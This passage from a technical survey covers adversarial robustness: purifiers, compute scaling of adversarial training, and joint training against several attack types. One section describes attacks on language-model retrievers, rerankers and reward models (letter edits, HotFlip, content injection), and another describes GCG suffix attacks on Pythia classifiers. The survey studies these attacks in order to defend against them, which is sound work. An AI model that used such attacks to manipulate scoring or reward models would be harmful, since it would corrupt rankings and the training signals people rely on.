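A single autoencoder protected the ResNet about as well as separate adversarial training did, and it protected the other two classifiers better. Robust training needs a large network, and the autoencoder probably supplied the capacity that the small classifier lacked.

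Protecting a classifier that had played no part in training was harder. On MNIST's handwritten digits, an autoencoder trained only to get the right labels gave an unseen classifier 28.75% clean accuracy. People could not recognise its reconstructions, so it had apparently learned to encode images in a way that worked only for the training classifiers. Vaishnavi and colleagues added a penalty for differing from the original image, and the unseen classifier then reached 98.12% clean and 85.33% robust accuracy. The same change gave 49.67% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, below the 61.28% from adversarially training that classifier directly, and it failed on CIFAR-10.

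#### CRoPD: attacking the preprocessor alone

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this dependence by leaving the classifier out of the attack. Their method, CRoPD, trains an autoencoder with two loss terms. The first penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second is low when an attacked image's compressed code is closer to that of its clean version than to those of other images. The attack takes a single step and needs only the autoencoder's gradients.

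The large pretrained model behind the autoencoder can stay frozen, but the owner trains a new final layer on reconstructed images. This training takes little compute and requires no attacks, but CRoPD cannot be added to an existing classifier without any retraining.

Liu and colleagues prove that the downstream loss under attack is at most the clean loss plus an amount that shrinks as the second term does. This amount also depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change when the code changes. That sensitivity could be enormous for a decoder followed by a large network, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the design than for guaranteeing a low loss under attack.

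On CIFAR-10, CRoPD raised accuracy against 20 steps of PGD from 1.19% to 40.31% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.56% to 79.31%. The paper also reports 66.05% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack should be the stronger test, so 40.31% is the better guide. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56.59% under PGD and only 18.25% under AutoAttack. An autoencoder never trained on attacks scored 18.48% under AutoAttack, so the adversarial training seems to have added nothing on that dataset.

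Liu and colleagues had the resources to compare CRoPD with full adversarial fine-tuning on only one two-class task, telling aeroplanes from cars. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 95.39% robust accuracy against PGD. CRoPD gave 80.28% with an ordinary final layer and 87.03% with an adversarially trained one.

#### ADBM: teaching a diffusion model about attacks

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, start from a diffusion purifier that already works to some extent with any classifier. DiffPure relies on its denoising network to mistake the attack for part of the random noise. ADBM fine-tunes the network to do this deliberately. At the noise level where purification begins, the network's target changes from the random noise e to

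e + (√a / √(1−a)) · δ,

where δ is the attack and a is the share of the image's variance that survives the noise. The extra term shrinks to zero as the noise level falls.

In the DiffPure example, an attacker had raised a pixel from 120 to 128, the random draw was 0.5, √a was 0.947 and √(1−a) was 0.321. The attacker's change is 0.063 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so the new target is 0.5 + 2.95 × 0.063, or about 0.685, which is exactly the estimate that brings the pixel back to 120.

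Each fine-tuning step goes as follows:

1. Choose a noise level and a random noise pattern, and keep both fixed for the whole step.
2. Denoise the image and give the result to a frozen classifier.
3. Adjust the attack with three steps of PGD to raise the classifier's loss.
4. Update the diffusion model towards the new target.

With fixed noise, the attack doesn't have to average its gradient over many random runs. When Li and colleagues let the noise or its level vary, or attacked without the classifier, average robust accuracy over three attack types fell from 53.5% to about 50%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%.

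Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the number used to train the original diffusion model. The reduction in computation is smaller because, by the usual count, a 3-step attack makes each step take about four times as much computation.

Li and colleagues tested the purifiers DiffPure and ADBM with a stronger attack than the one originally used on DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 42.2% accuracy under attack and ADBM 47.7%. Their clean accuracy was 92.5% and 91.9%. ADBM also improved on DiffPure by 5.3 points against l1 attacks and 2.5 points against l2 attacks, although its training used only l∞ attacks. However, the best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 70.72% at the same l∞ budget.

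ADBM carries over to new classifiers much better than the 2019 autoencoder. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it against one large convolutional network and then placed it in front of two others. The table gives average robust accuracy over the three attack types.

| Classifier | DiffPure | ADBM, fine-tuned against a different classifier | ADBM, fine-tuned against this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 48.8% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
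| Vision transformer | 39.5% | 43.2% | 45.1% |

The smaller convolutional network got nearly all of the benefit, and the transformer got about two thirds. Changing the classifier should weaken ADBM less than the autoencoder, because ADBM's underlying diffusion model was never fitted to a classifier.

### What theory says about reuse

These experiments leave open whether robustness can in principle carry over to a task the model was not trained on. Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that it can in a simplified setting. The model receives correctly labelled, unaltered examples of a new task and must then label an input that an attacker may have changed. Doing this without any change to the model's weights is called in-context learning.

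Each task has two classes, whose inputs form two bell-shaped clouds on opposite sides of zero. The clouds differ between tasks only in their rotation. The transformer is linear, meaning it lacks the softmax function that transformers normally use to set how much attention each part of the input gets.

For independent features, the best classifier under an l2 attack gives each feature the weight

mean / (variance + τ),

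where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. For example, suppose that one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The second feature is weak but very consistent, so without an attack it deserves ten times the weight of the first. An attacker who can move the input by 0.51 can easily reverse it. For that budget τ is 1, and the best weights change completely:

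| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack of size 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without attacks | 1 and 10 | 92.1% | 1.4% |
| Best under attack | 0.50 and 0.10 | 84.6% | 69.1% |

Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially trained on many such tasks, approaches the best possible robust error on every rotation, including those not seen in training. The remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of labelled examples per task. With ordinary training, a gap remains even with unlimited data, except in the simplest cases. An earlier result by Kumano and colleagues covered only single-layer models and data with two sizes of feature, and didn't directly guarantee robust accuracy.

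The robust model is less accurate on clean inputs, as the table shows. It also needs more training examples. One example is enough to bring ordinary prediction within a fixed margin of its best possible error, but robust prediction needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of features.

This setting is much simpler than the ones deployed models face. The tasks differ only by rotation, so the model can learn once which features are fragile and use that for every task, but real tasks may not share their fragile features. The best τ also depends on the budget, so a model trained for one budget has the wrong weights for another.

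Kumano tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes absent from training. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. Kumano says the approach's practical value at the scale of modern pretraining is still unknown.

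### What the classifiers must have in common

One objection is that training once works only for classifiers that share an encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo could use the same robust encoder because both had been built on the same version of CLIP, but InternVL needed its own. A company whose twenty classifiers use five different encoders would have to train five times, and again whenever it adopted a new encoder.

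For encoders the objection is correct but minor, because each repeat takes few resources. FARE needs no labels and took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP, and InternVL's version needed one machine. The saving disappears only if nearly every classifier has its own encoder, counting encoders that developers fine-tuned for a particular task. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to such a fine-tuned model after its training, but then each model needs its own FARE run.

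Preprocessors instead need a shared type of input, just as DiffPure needs a separate diffusion model for each kind of data. Robust accuracy can fall even when the new photographs are similar to the training ones. When Liu and colleagues trained CRoPD on CIFAR-100 and used it on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 10.84%, compared with 40.31% for the version trained on CIFAR-10, although both datasets contain small colour photographs of the same size.

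Sharing an encoder also gives attackers a single target. The images that ruined OpenFlamingo's captions did little harm to LLaVA once it had a FARE encoder, but Schlarmann and colleagues had built them against the original CLIP. The researchers have published the robust encoders, so an attacker can now build images against those directly, and one successful image might work on every model that uses the same encoder.

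## How adversarial training costs grow with robustness, classifiers and attack types

Training for robustness once and reusing the result is worthwhile only if repeating adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Each adversarial training update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, but the total also depends on how much robustness the owner wants from each model, how many models they have, and how many types of attack they expect. Each of these factors increases the total at a different rate.

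### More robustness from one model

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how much robustness extra computation buys. They varied the size of the network (36 to 266 million parameters), the loss, the number of attack steps (1 to 10) and the length of training, and gave some networks a million synthetic images as well. All this took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They then sorted the runs into 19 bands by training compute, took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each band, and fitted the curve

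accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or 1.023, so a model at 60% would reach 61.4%. Electricity use has an exponent of 0.95 in the same study, so it rises about ninefold for the same increase in compute.

The paper gives the exponent to only two decimals, and the rounding makes a big difference over long distances:

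| True exponent | Accuracy after a tenfold increase, from 60% | Extra compute to get from 60% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 60.7% | 25 trillion times |
| 0.010 | 61.4% | 5 million times |
| 0.015 | 62.1% | 29,000 times |

The curve was a poor forecast, so the prospects may be better than even the most favourable row suggests. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%. The study's most demanding recipe took more than 16 days on four GPUs, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A few months later, Bartoldson and colleagues used about 34 times as much compute and reached 73.71%, while the curve predicted about 62%.

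The main difference was probably the data, since their network trained on about 300 million different synthetic images instead of one million. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that additional compute improved robustness much more when training included synthetic images. They also had trouble matching earlier work, and their version of one published recipe reached 59.92% accuracy instead of the reported 63.58%. The exponent of 0.01 is best understood as describing how robustness improves with larger networks and stronger attacks when few new images are available.

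### A formula that includes the data

Bartoldson and colleagues built the data into their formula. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and almost never showed a network the same image twice. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. Across more than 200 runs, the loss under attack closely followed

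loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. For perfect images, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. The first term is the loss from having too small a network and the second is the loss from having too few images. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Worse images raise this floor, because the formula multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16. They also change B.

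Training takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, compared with the usual 6 × N × D for language models. The attack explains a factor of nine of the difference, and most of the rest arises because these networks apply each weight at many places in an image. For good images, the most compute-efficient way to lower the loss is to increase N and D at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a network and a dataset that are each about three times as large. Each such tenfold increase closes about a quarter of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor.

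The team also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy. Putting their constants through both formulas gives these predictions for accuracy against 40 steps of PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training compute, FLOPs | Best synthetic images they had (FID 1.65) | Perfect synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²² | 76% | 81% |
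| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The first row of the table is close to an actual training run. The record network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, for which the formula predicts 74% accuracy. The other rows are extrapolations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024, and that accuracy would level off near 90% however much compute was used.

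The runs behind the fit went up to only about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so a small error in either exponent could change the 10³⁰ estimate by several powers of ten. The plateau also depends on the formula. A more complicated formula that was also fitted has a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to a plateau of about 87%, instead of 0.48. These uncertainties don't change the conclusion that more compute alone won't solve the problem.

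Some compute can be saved at the current level of robustness. The previous record holder used too large a network for its training compute, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less. They also predict that a network half the compute-optimal size can reach the same robustness with about 10% more training compute. The extra training is worthwhile for a classifier that will process millions of inputs, because a smaller network uses less compute on each one.

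### Images that people also get wrong

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that part of the test is impossible to classify correctly. To check, three members of the team labelled the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and later labelled the same images without the attack. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the formula's plateau.

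Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the attack itself causes the remaining error. An attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 can sometimes alter a picture so much that it no longer shows its labelled class. They counted an image as invalid unless at least two of four labellers (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, average human accuracy rises to 96.46%, while the network's is 79.49%.

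Three labellers from the research team are a small and unusual sample. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so their 90.46% accuracy doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for humans. The close match with the plateau may be partly luck, since the other formula gives a plateau of 87%. The invalid images make up 7% of the test set, which accounts for most but not all of the missing 10%. Still, the finding matters for anyone setting a budget, because no defence should be expected to gain the last few percentage points on this benchmark.

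The resources needed for robustness also depend on how hard the test is. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the attack success rate falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size, a far larger improvement than either study found on CIFAR-10. But that rate is averaged over random perturbations, masks and ordinary image corruptions, none of which an attacker optimised against the model.

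### More classifiers and more attack types

Suppose a company trains each of its classifiers from scratch, and each attack type adds 8 times the compute of an ordinary training run. The 8 is rounded up from the earlier FLOP count of 7.7 for a 10-step attack with the plain loss. A classifier trained jointly on three attack types then takes as much compute as 1 + 3 × 8 = 25 ordinary runs, and twenty such classifiers take as much as 20 × 25 = 500 ordinary runs.

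| | 1 attack type | 3 attack types | 5 attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 classifier | 9 | 25 | 41 |
| 5 classifiers | 45 | 125 | 205 |
| 20 classifiers | 180 | 500 | 820 |

The two quantities multiply because an attack used in training has to follow the gradients of the network being trained, so images that fool one classifier can't simply be reused to train the next. If the company replaces every classifier once a year, the 500 recurs every year.

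The grid assumes that the classifiers are equally large, share no weights and are each trained from scratch, and that training runs every attack on every image. Few companies would meet all four conditions. The table shows how the figure of 500 changes when one or more of the last three conditions don't hold. The fine-tuning rows assume, for illustration, that fine-tuning takes a tenth as many updates as full training.

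| Way of training 20 classifiers on 3 attack types | Total |
|---|---|
| Every attack on every image, from scratch | 500 |
| One attack per image, chosen at random | 180 |
| Train each classifier on one attack type, then fine-tune on all three | 230 |
| Fine-tune robust networks that someone else has trained | 50 |
| Train one shared encoder on all three, then add 20 ordinary final layers | Slightly over 25 |

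Choosing one of the three attacks at random each time avoids the extra computation of adding attack types, but each type then gets only a third of the training. This comparison leaves out whether the resulting classifier is as robust and how much accuracy joint training loses.

Good evidence supports starting from a robust checkpoint, the saved weights of a network that has already had adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) took a ResNet-18 that was robust to l∞ attacks and fine-tuned it for 15 passes through CIFAR-10. Its union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack type, reached 43.2%. Full joint training on the worst of the attacks reached 43.3% but took much longer, even when the time spent training the original l∞ network is counted as part of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for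 a single pass came within 0.6 to 2.5 points of the usual three passes.

The shortcut depends on starting from a robust network. When the same fine-tuning began from an ordinary network, clean accuracy dropped sharply and union accuracy stayed lower, even after 15 passes. With a robust checkpoint, covering extra attack types therefore takes little additional training, but each new classifier still needs its own adversarial training unless a suitable robust network already exists for its task. Public robust networks exist for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but a company that sorts invoices or scans for malware would probably have to train its own.

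Sharing robust weights, as with the CLIP encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues, avoids repeating adversarial training for each extra classifier. But the shared-encoder approach in the table provides less protection, since swapping only the encoder gave at best about half the robustness of using attacks throughout a model's training.

The assumption that the classifiers are equal in size may matter most. *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, a 2024 benchmark for automated network design, is a rare example of thousands of separate robust trainings. It covers 6,466 small architectures, each adversarially trained on three image datasets. The training took 107,000 GPU-hours, or about 5.5 for each combination of network and dataset. The 16-day run on four GPUs that Debenedetti and colleagues describe took more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed, but one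 large robust network can take as much compute as a few hundred small ones. If a company had nineteen small classifiers and one very large one, the large one would take most of the training compute.

### Four attack methods on text-scoring models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) covers models that score texts. A retriever finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker sorts those passages, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. An attacker tries to make a bad text score higher than a good one.

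The team trained all three kinds of model against four attack methods:

- Rudimentary edits insert, delete or swap letters and words.
- HotFlip uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace.
- PGD shifts the numerical representation of each token.
- Content injection inserts an unrelated sentence, or the search query itself, into a text.

Training against all four attacks together took 20 GPU-hours for a retriever with about 110 million parameters, 160 for a reranker with 600 million and 36 for a reward model with 3 billion, all on Nvidia H100s. The reward model, though the largest, took less than a quarter as long as the reranker, presumably because the training data differed. The paper gives no times for ordinary training, so we can't tell how much time the defence added.

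The method avoids most of the growth in the grid. Running four 10-step attacks on every text would take 33 times as much compute as an ordinary update. Tamber and colleagues instead used single-step attacks, applying PGD to every text along with one of the other three methods, chosen at random for each text. By the forward-pass count, this should take about four times as much compute as an ordinary update, and adding a fifth method to the random choice would add very little.

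The table gives the reranker's results. The first three attacks edit an irrelevant passage and succeed if it reaches first place. Natural word swaps use a language model to suggest plausible replacements, and none of the training methods included them. Sentence injection succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises a relevant passage's score. The last column gives a standard measure of ranking quality on ordinary searches, and higher scores are better.

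| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip | Natural word swaps | Sentence injection | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Rudimentary edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| PGD | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Injection | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.20% | 61.9 |
| All four | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.32% | 62.4 |

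Training against injection almost eliminated injection but did nothing against the other attacks. Training on edits or token swaps did nothing against injection, so an owner concerned about both kinds of attack has to train on both. Combined training gave the broadest protection, although the reranker trained only on HotFlip resisted HotFlip better than the one with combined training.

Attack success rates are high partly because the attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits and try 256 candidates in each. Combined training more than doubled the average number of edits an attack needed, from 122 to 273 with rudimentary changes and from 62 to 151 with HotFlip. Ranking quality rose slightly, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers clean accuracy. On standard benchmarks, though, the combined reward model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 62.9 against 63.3.

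Testing used a large share of the compute. Running the HotFlip test on one reward model took about 24 hours on an H100, two thirds of the GPU time needed to train it against all four methods.

### Defence compute for Pythia classifiers of eight sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the examples and computation needed for adversarial training change with the size of a text classifier. They used classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to find ten tokens that change the classifier's answer when added to the end of a text. In each round of training, they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 clean and attacked texts. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

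In a preregistered analysis of Howe and colleagues' public data, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much compute adversarial training needed to reach a set level of robustness. The data covered eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each model, Canale added up the compute spent on finding attacks and training on them until GCG succeeded at most 10% of the time at two checks in a row. Accuracy on ordinary texts also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value.

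On spam detection, the compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times the defence compute and about 40% as many training examples. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N here, so the defence became relatively cheaper, falling from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents on three other tasks were lower:

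| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or ordinary email | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Whether two passwords match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Which of two words is longer | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

These percentages are much smaller than the ninefold increase on CIFAR-10, mainly because they compare the defence compute with pretraining. The Pythia classifiers started from pretrained weights and needed only a few thousand further examples, whereas training the image networks involved an attack on every image from the beginning. Defending twenty small classifiers built on one pretrained model, at 0.3% each, would take compute equal to 6% of that model's pretraining. The comparison would be less reassuring to a company that didn't pay for the pretraining, since its own bill would be mostly for fine-tuning and attacks.

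The exponent may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest 5, and strengthened the attack more slowly for the small models, so that every size would use a similar amount of compute. Canale acknowledges that this probably inflated the compute figures for the small models and so flattened the curve. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the differing recipes lowered the overall exponent.

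The result also covers only one attack. Canale looked at models trained on random tokens, a much simpler attack than GCG, and none of any size reduced GCG's success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were 15% to 35%. Training on a simpler attack to save money can thus still mean spending on a defence that is inadequate. Howe and colleagues also found that models trained on GCG, whatever their size, did not reliably resist it when the attacker put the tokens at the start of the text instead of the end.

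For every model size on the spam task, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks on chatbots by the compute they take, found that attacks on larger models took more compute, but the models were not necessarily much harder to jailbreak.

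### A cost report for a whole set of classifiers

None of these studies compares the cost of protecting twenty real classifiers in different ways. Debenedetti and colleagues note that popular robustness benchmarks leave out training cost, so a leaderboard can't show whether a method is efficient or simply used more compute. The grid's figure of 500 is calculated, and the measured cases cover either one model at a time or thousands of small ones with no alternative defence for comparison.

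A useful comparison would use a fixed set of classifiers covering several architectures, several kinds of data and at least one very large model. It would also set targets in advance, for example 60% robust accuracy against each of three attack types with a loss of no more than 2 points of clean accuracy. Each team would then report how much compute it used to get every classifier to those targets. Canale's analysis already has this form for a single attack, and it sensibly records when a model never reached the target instead of leaving that model out.

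The report would have to include the work that papers usually omit, such as choosing settings, repeating runs that collapsed and testing the finished models. In a separate experiment on correcting language models' behaviour, Canale found that evaluation took 45% to 71% of GPU time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. For a purifier, the report would add the compute needed to run it on every input over the classifiers' working life. It should also include replacing a few of the classifiers halfway through, because a component that works with any classifier would need no further training, while adversarial training would have to start again for each new model.

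## Protection against several attack types and against unforeseen ones

Adversarial training against one attack type usually gives much less protection against others. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on l∞ changes of up to 0.03, slightly less than the usual 8/255. It kept 50.7% accuracy against that attack but only 16.0% against l1 changes of up to 12. A company that expects both attacks could pay to train on both, or it could install a purifier developed without attack examples and hope that it works equally well against every attack. Either defence will also face attacks that nobody planned for.

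### Three schemes for joint training

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two simple schemes that run an attack of each type on every training image. The average scheme trains on all the attacked versions, which lowers the mean error across attack types. The maximum scheme trains only on the version with the highest loss, which lowers the error against an attacker who picks the worst type for each image. Union accuracy measures robustness to that attacker.

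The attack computation in both schemes grows in proportion to the number of attack types, as in the earlier cost grid. Each attack follows its own path through the possible images, so it needs its own gradients at every step. The best step also depends on how the threat model measures change. Here are the three kinds of step for a four-pixel image with invented gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Predicted rise in loss |
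|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.40 | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.90 | |
| l∞ step of size 2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 3.16 |
| l2 step of size 3 | +1.18 | −0.09 | −0.74 | −2.66 | 3.05 |
| l1 step of size 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 3.60 |

A plain l1 attack changes only the pixel value with the steepest gradient at each step, so it is very slow on an image with thousands of values. Tramèr and Boneh's faster version spreads each step over the values with the largest gradients and skips pixels that are already fully black or white and can't move further.

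Maini and colleagues' scheme, multi-steepest descent, builds one attack out of all the types:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Take one trial step of each type, and project each result back into that type's budget.
3. Measure the loss of each trial image and keep the image with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from that image.

The attack can therefore switch type from one step to the next, which separate attacks can't do. It also takes less computation, because all the trial steps use the same gradient. Counted in forward passes as before, ten steps against three types take about 40 passes, compared with 60 for three separate attacks and 20 for a single one. Computation still rises with the number of types, but about half as fast as with separate attacks.

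These are Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 0.03 in l∞, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1:

| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi-steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

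Multi-steepest descent's 12-point lead over the maximum scheme disappeared in a later comparison. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports union accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs, of 44.0% for the maximum scheme, 43.9% for multi-steepest descent and 40.1% for the average scheme. Tuning probably explains much of the difference between the two comparisons. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues found that the maximum scheme passed 40% union accuracy with only a tenth of the settings they tried, while multi-steepest descent passed 50% with about four tenths of them. The main advantages of multi-steepest descent now are that it needs less computation and is easier to tune.

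In the same comparison, running only one attack per image, chosen at random from the three types, gave a union accuracy of 40.4%. This is 3.6 points lower than the maximum scheme but takes about a third of the attack computation, so it may well be worthwhile for a company with twenty classifiers.

### A task on which no classifier can resist both attacks

Better training might eventually remove the conflict between attack types. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on some tasks it can't. Their theorem concerns a simple classification problem with four premises:

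1. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and they are equally common.
2. One strong feature is always +1 or −1, and matches the class with probability p.
3. There are also d weak features. Each is a separate draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, whose mean is η for class +1 and −η for class −1. The value of η is α/√d for some constant α, so it is tiny when d is large.
4. The attacker may either change every feature by up to 2η (an l∞ attack) or change the features by a total of up to 2 (an l1 attack).

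By the theorem, any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least one half, so no classifier does better on this average than one that always answers +1.

For example, let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and α be 3, so that η is 0.03. A single weak feature identifies the class only 51% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 identifies it 99.9% of the time. The table compares two classifiers.

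| Classifier uses | No attack | l∞ attack, 0.06 | l1 attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The l∞ attacker can move each feature by only 0.06, which is too little to reverse the strong feature, whose size is 1, but enough to reverse the mean of every weak feature at once. The l1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, but its total change of 2 makes almost no difference to the sum of the weak features, which is usually around 300.

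Combining the features doesn't help. Take an input from class +1 and let the l∞ attacker lower every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now follow the pattern of class −1, while the strong feature is still +1 with probability p. Now take an input from class −1 and let the l1 attacker reverse its strong feature. Its weak features also follow the pattern of class −1, and its strong feature is also +1 with probability p, so the two attacked inputs have the same distribution. Any label a classifier gives is therefore wrong for one of them. The same argument works with the classes swapped, and the two cases give the bound of one half.

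The result depends heavily on the fourth premise, because the budgets are just large enough to make the classes indistinguishable. If the l∞ budget in the example fell from 0.06 to 0.02, the sum of weak features would be right 84% of the time under that attack and still 99.9% under the l1 attack. The theorem shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but not how large it is for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh describe their distribution as much simpler than real data. They also prove a nearly identical bound for l∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

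On CIFAR-10 the conflict was moderate. With smaller budgets of 4/255 in l∞ and about 7.8 in l1, a network trained only on l∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only on l1 attacks kept 66.2%. Without a conflict, a single network could therefore have reached at most 66.2% union accuracy, and the maximum scheme reached 61.1%.

### Training that hid the gradients

The result on MNIST was much worse. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on l∞, l2 and l1 attacks, and its union accuracy was only about 50%. Networks trained on one attack type can do well on MNIST. In Maini and colleagues' tests, such networks reached 90.3% accuracy against l∞ attacks, 69.2% against l2 and 70.0% against l1.

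Part of the reason is that most of an MNIST image is black. The network learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, so an l∞ attacker, who may brighten each pixel by at most 0.3, could not affect its output by brightening the black background. An l1 or l2 attacker can brighten a few pixels well past the threshold. But the gradient for a black pixel is zero until its brightness crosses the threshold, so the gradient attacks used in training never found these changes. The network therefore appeared robust to them during training, but attacks that need no gradients found them easily.

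This weakens one argument for adversarial training, that standard attacks measure its networks' robustness fairly because the networks have usable gradients. Multi-steepest descent reduced the problem, with fewer threshold filters and 58.4% union accuracy, but didn't eliminate it. Tests of any jointly trained network should include gradient-free attacks.

Union accuracy also assumes that the attacker uses one type at a time. Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that split the budget, such as a smaller rotation followed by a smaller l∞ change. For networks trained on both types, this lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing l∞ and l1 changes on CIFAR-10 had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. They prove that such a mixture gives no advantage against a linear classifier, and neural networks are often close to linear near an image.

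### RAMP

For two attack types, Jiang and colleagues write the union error as

union error = error under the harder attack + share of images that fall only to the other attack.

In Maini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, the l∞ attack succeeded on 52.0% of images, and the l2 and l1 attacks succeeded on only another 1.0%. With joint training, nearly all the images that resisted the l∞ attack also resisted the other two. Most of the remaining error came from the l∞ attack, which the network has to keep resisting while it learns to resist the others.

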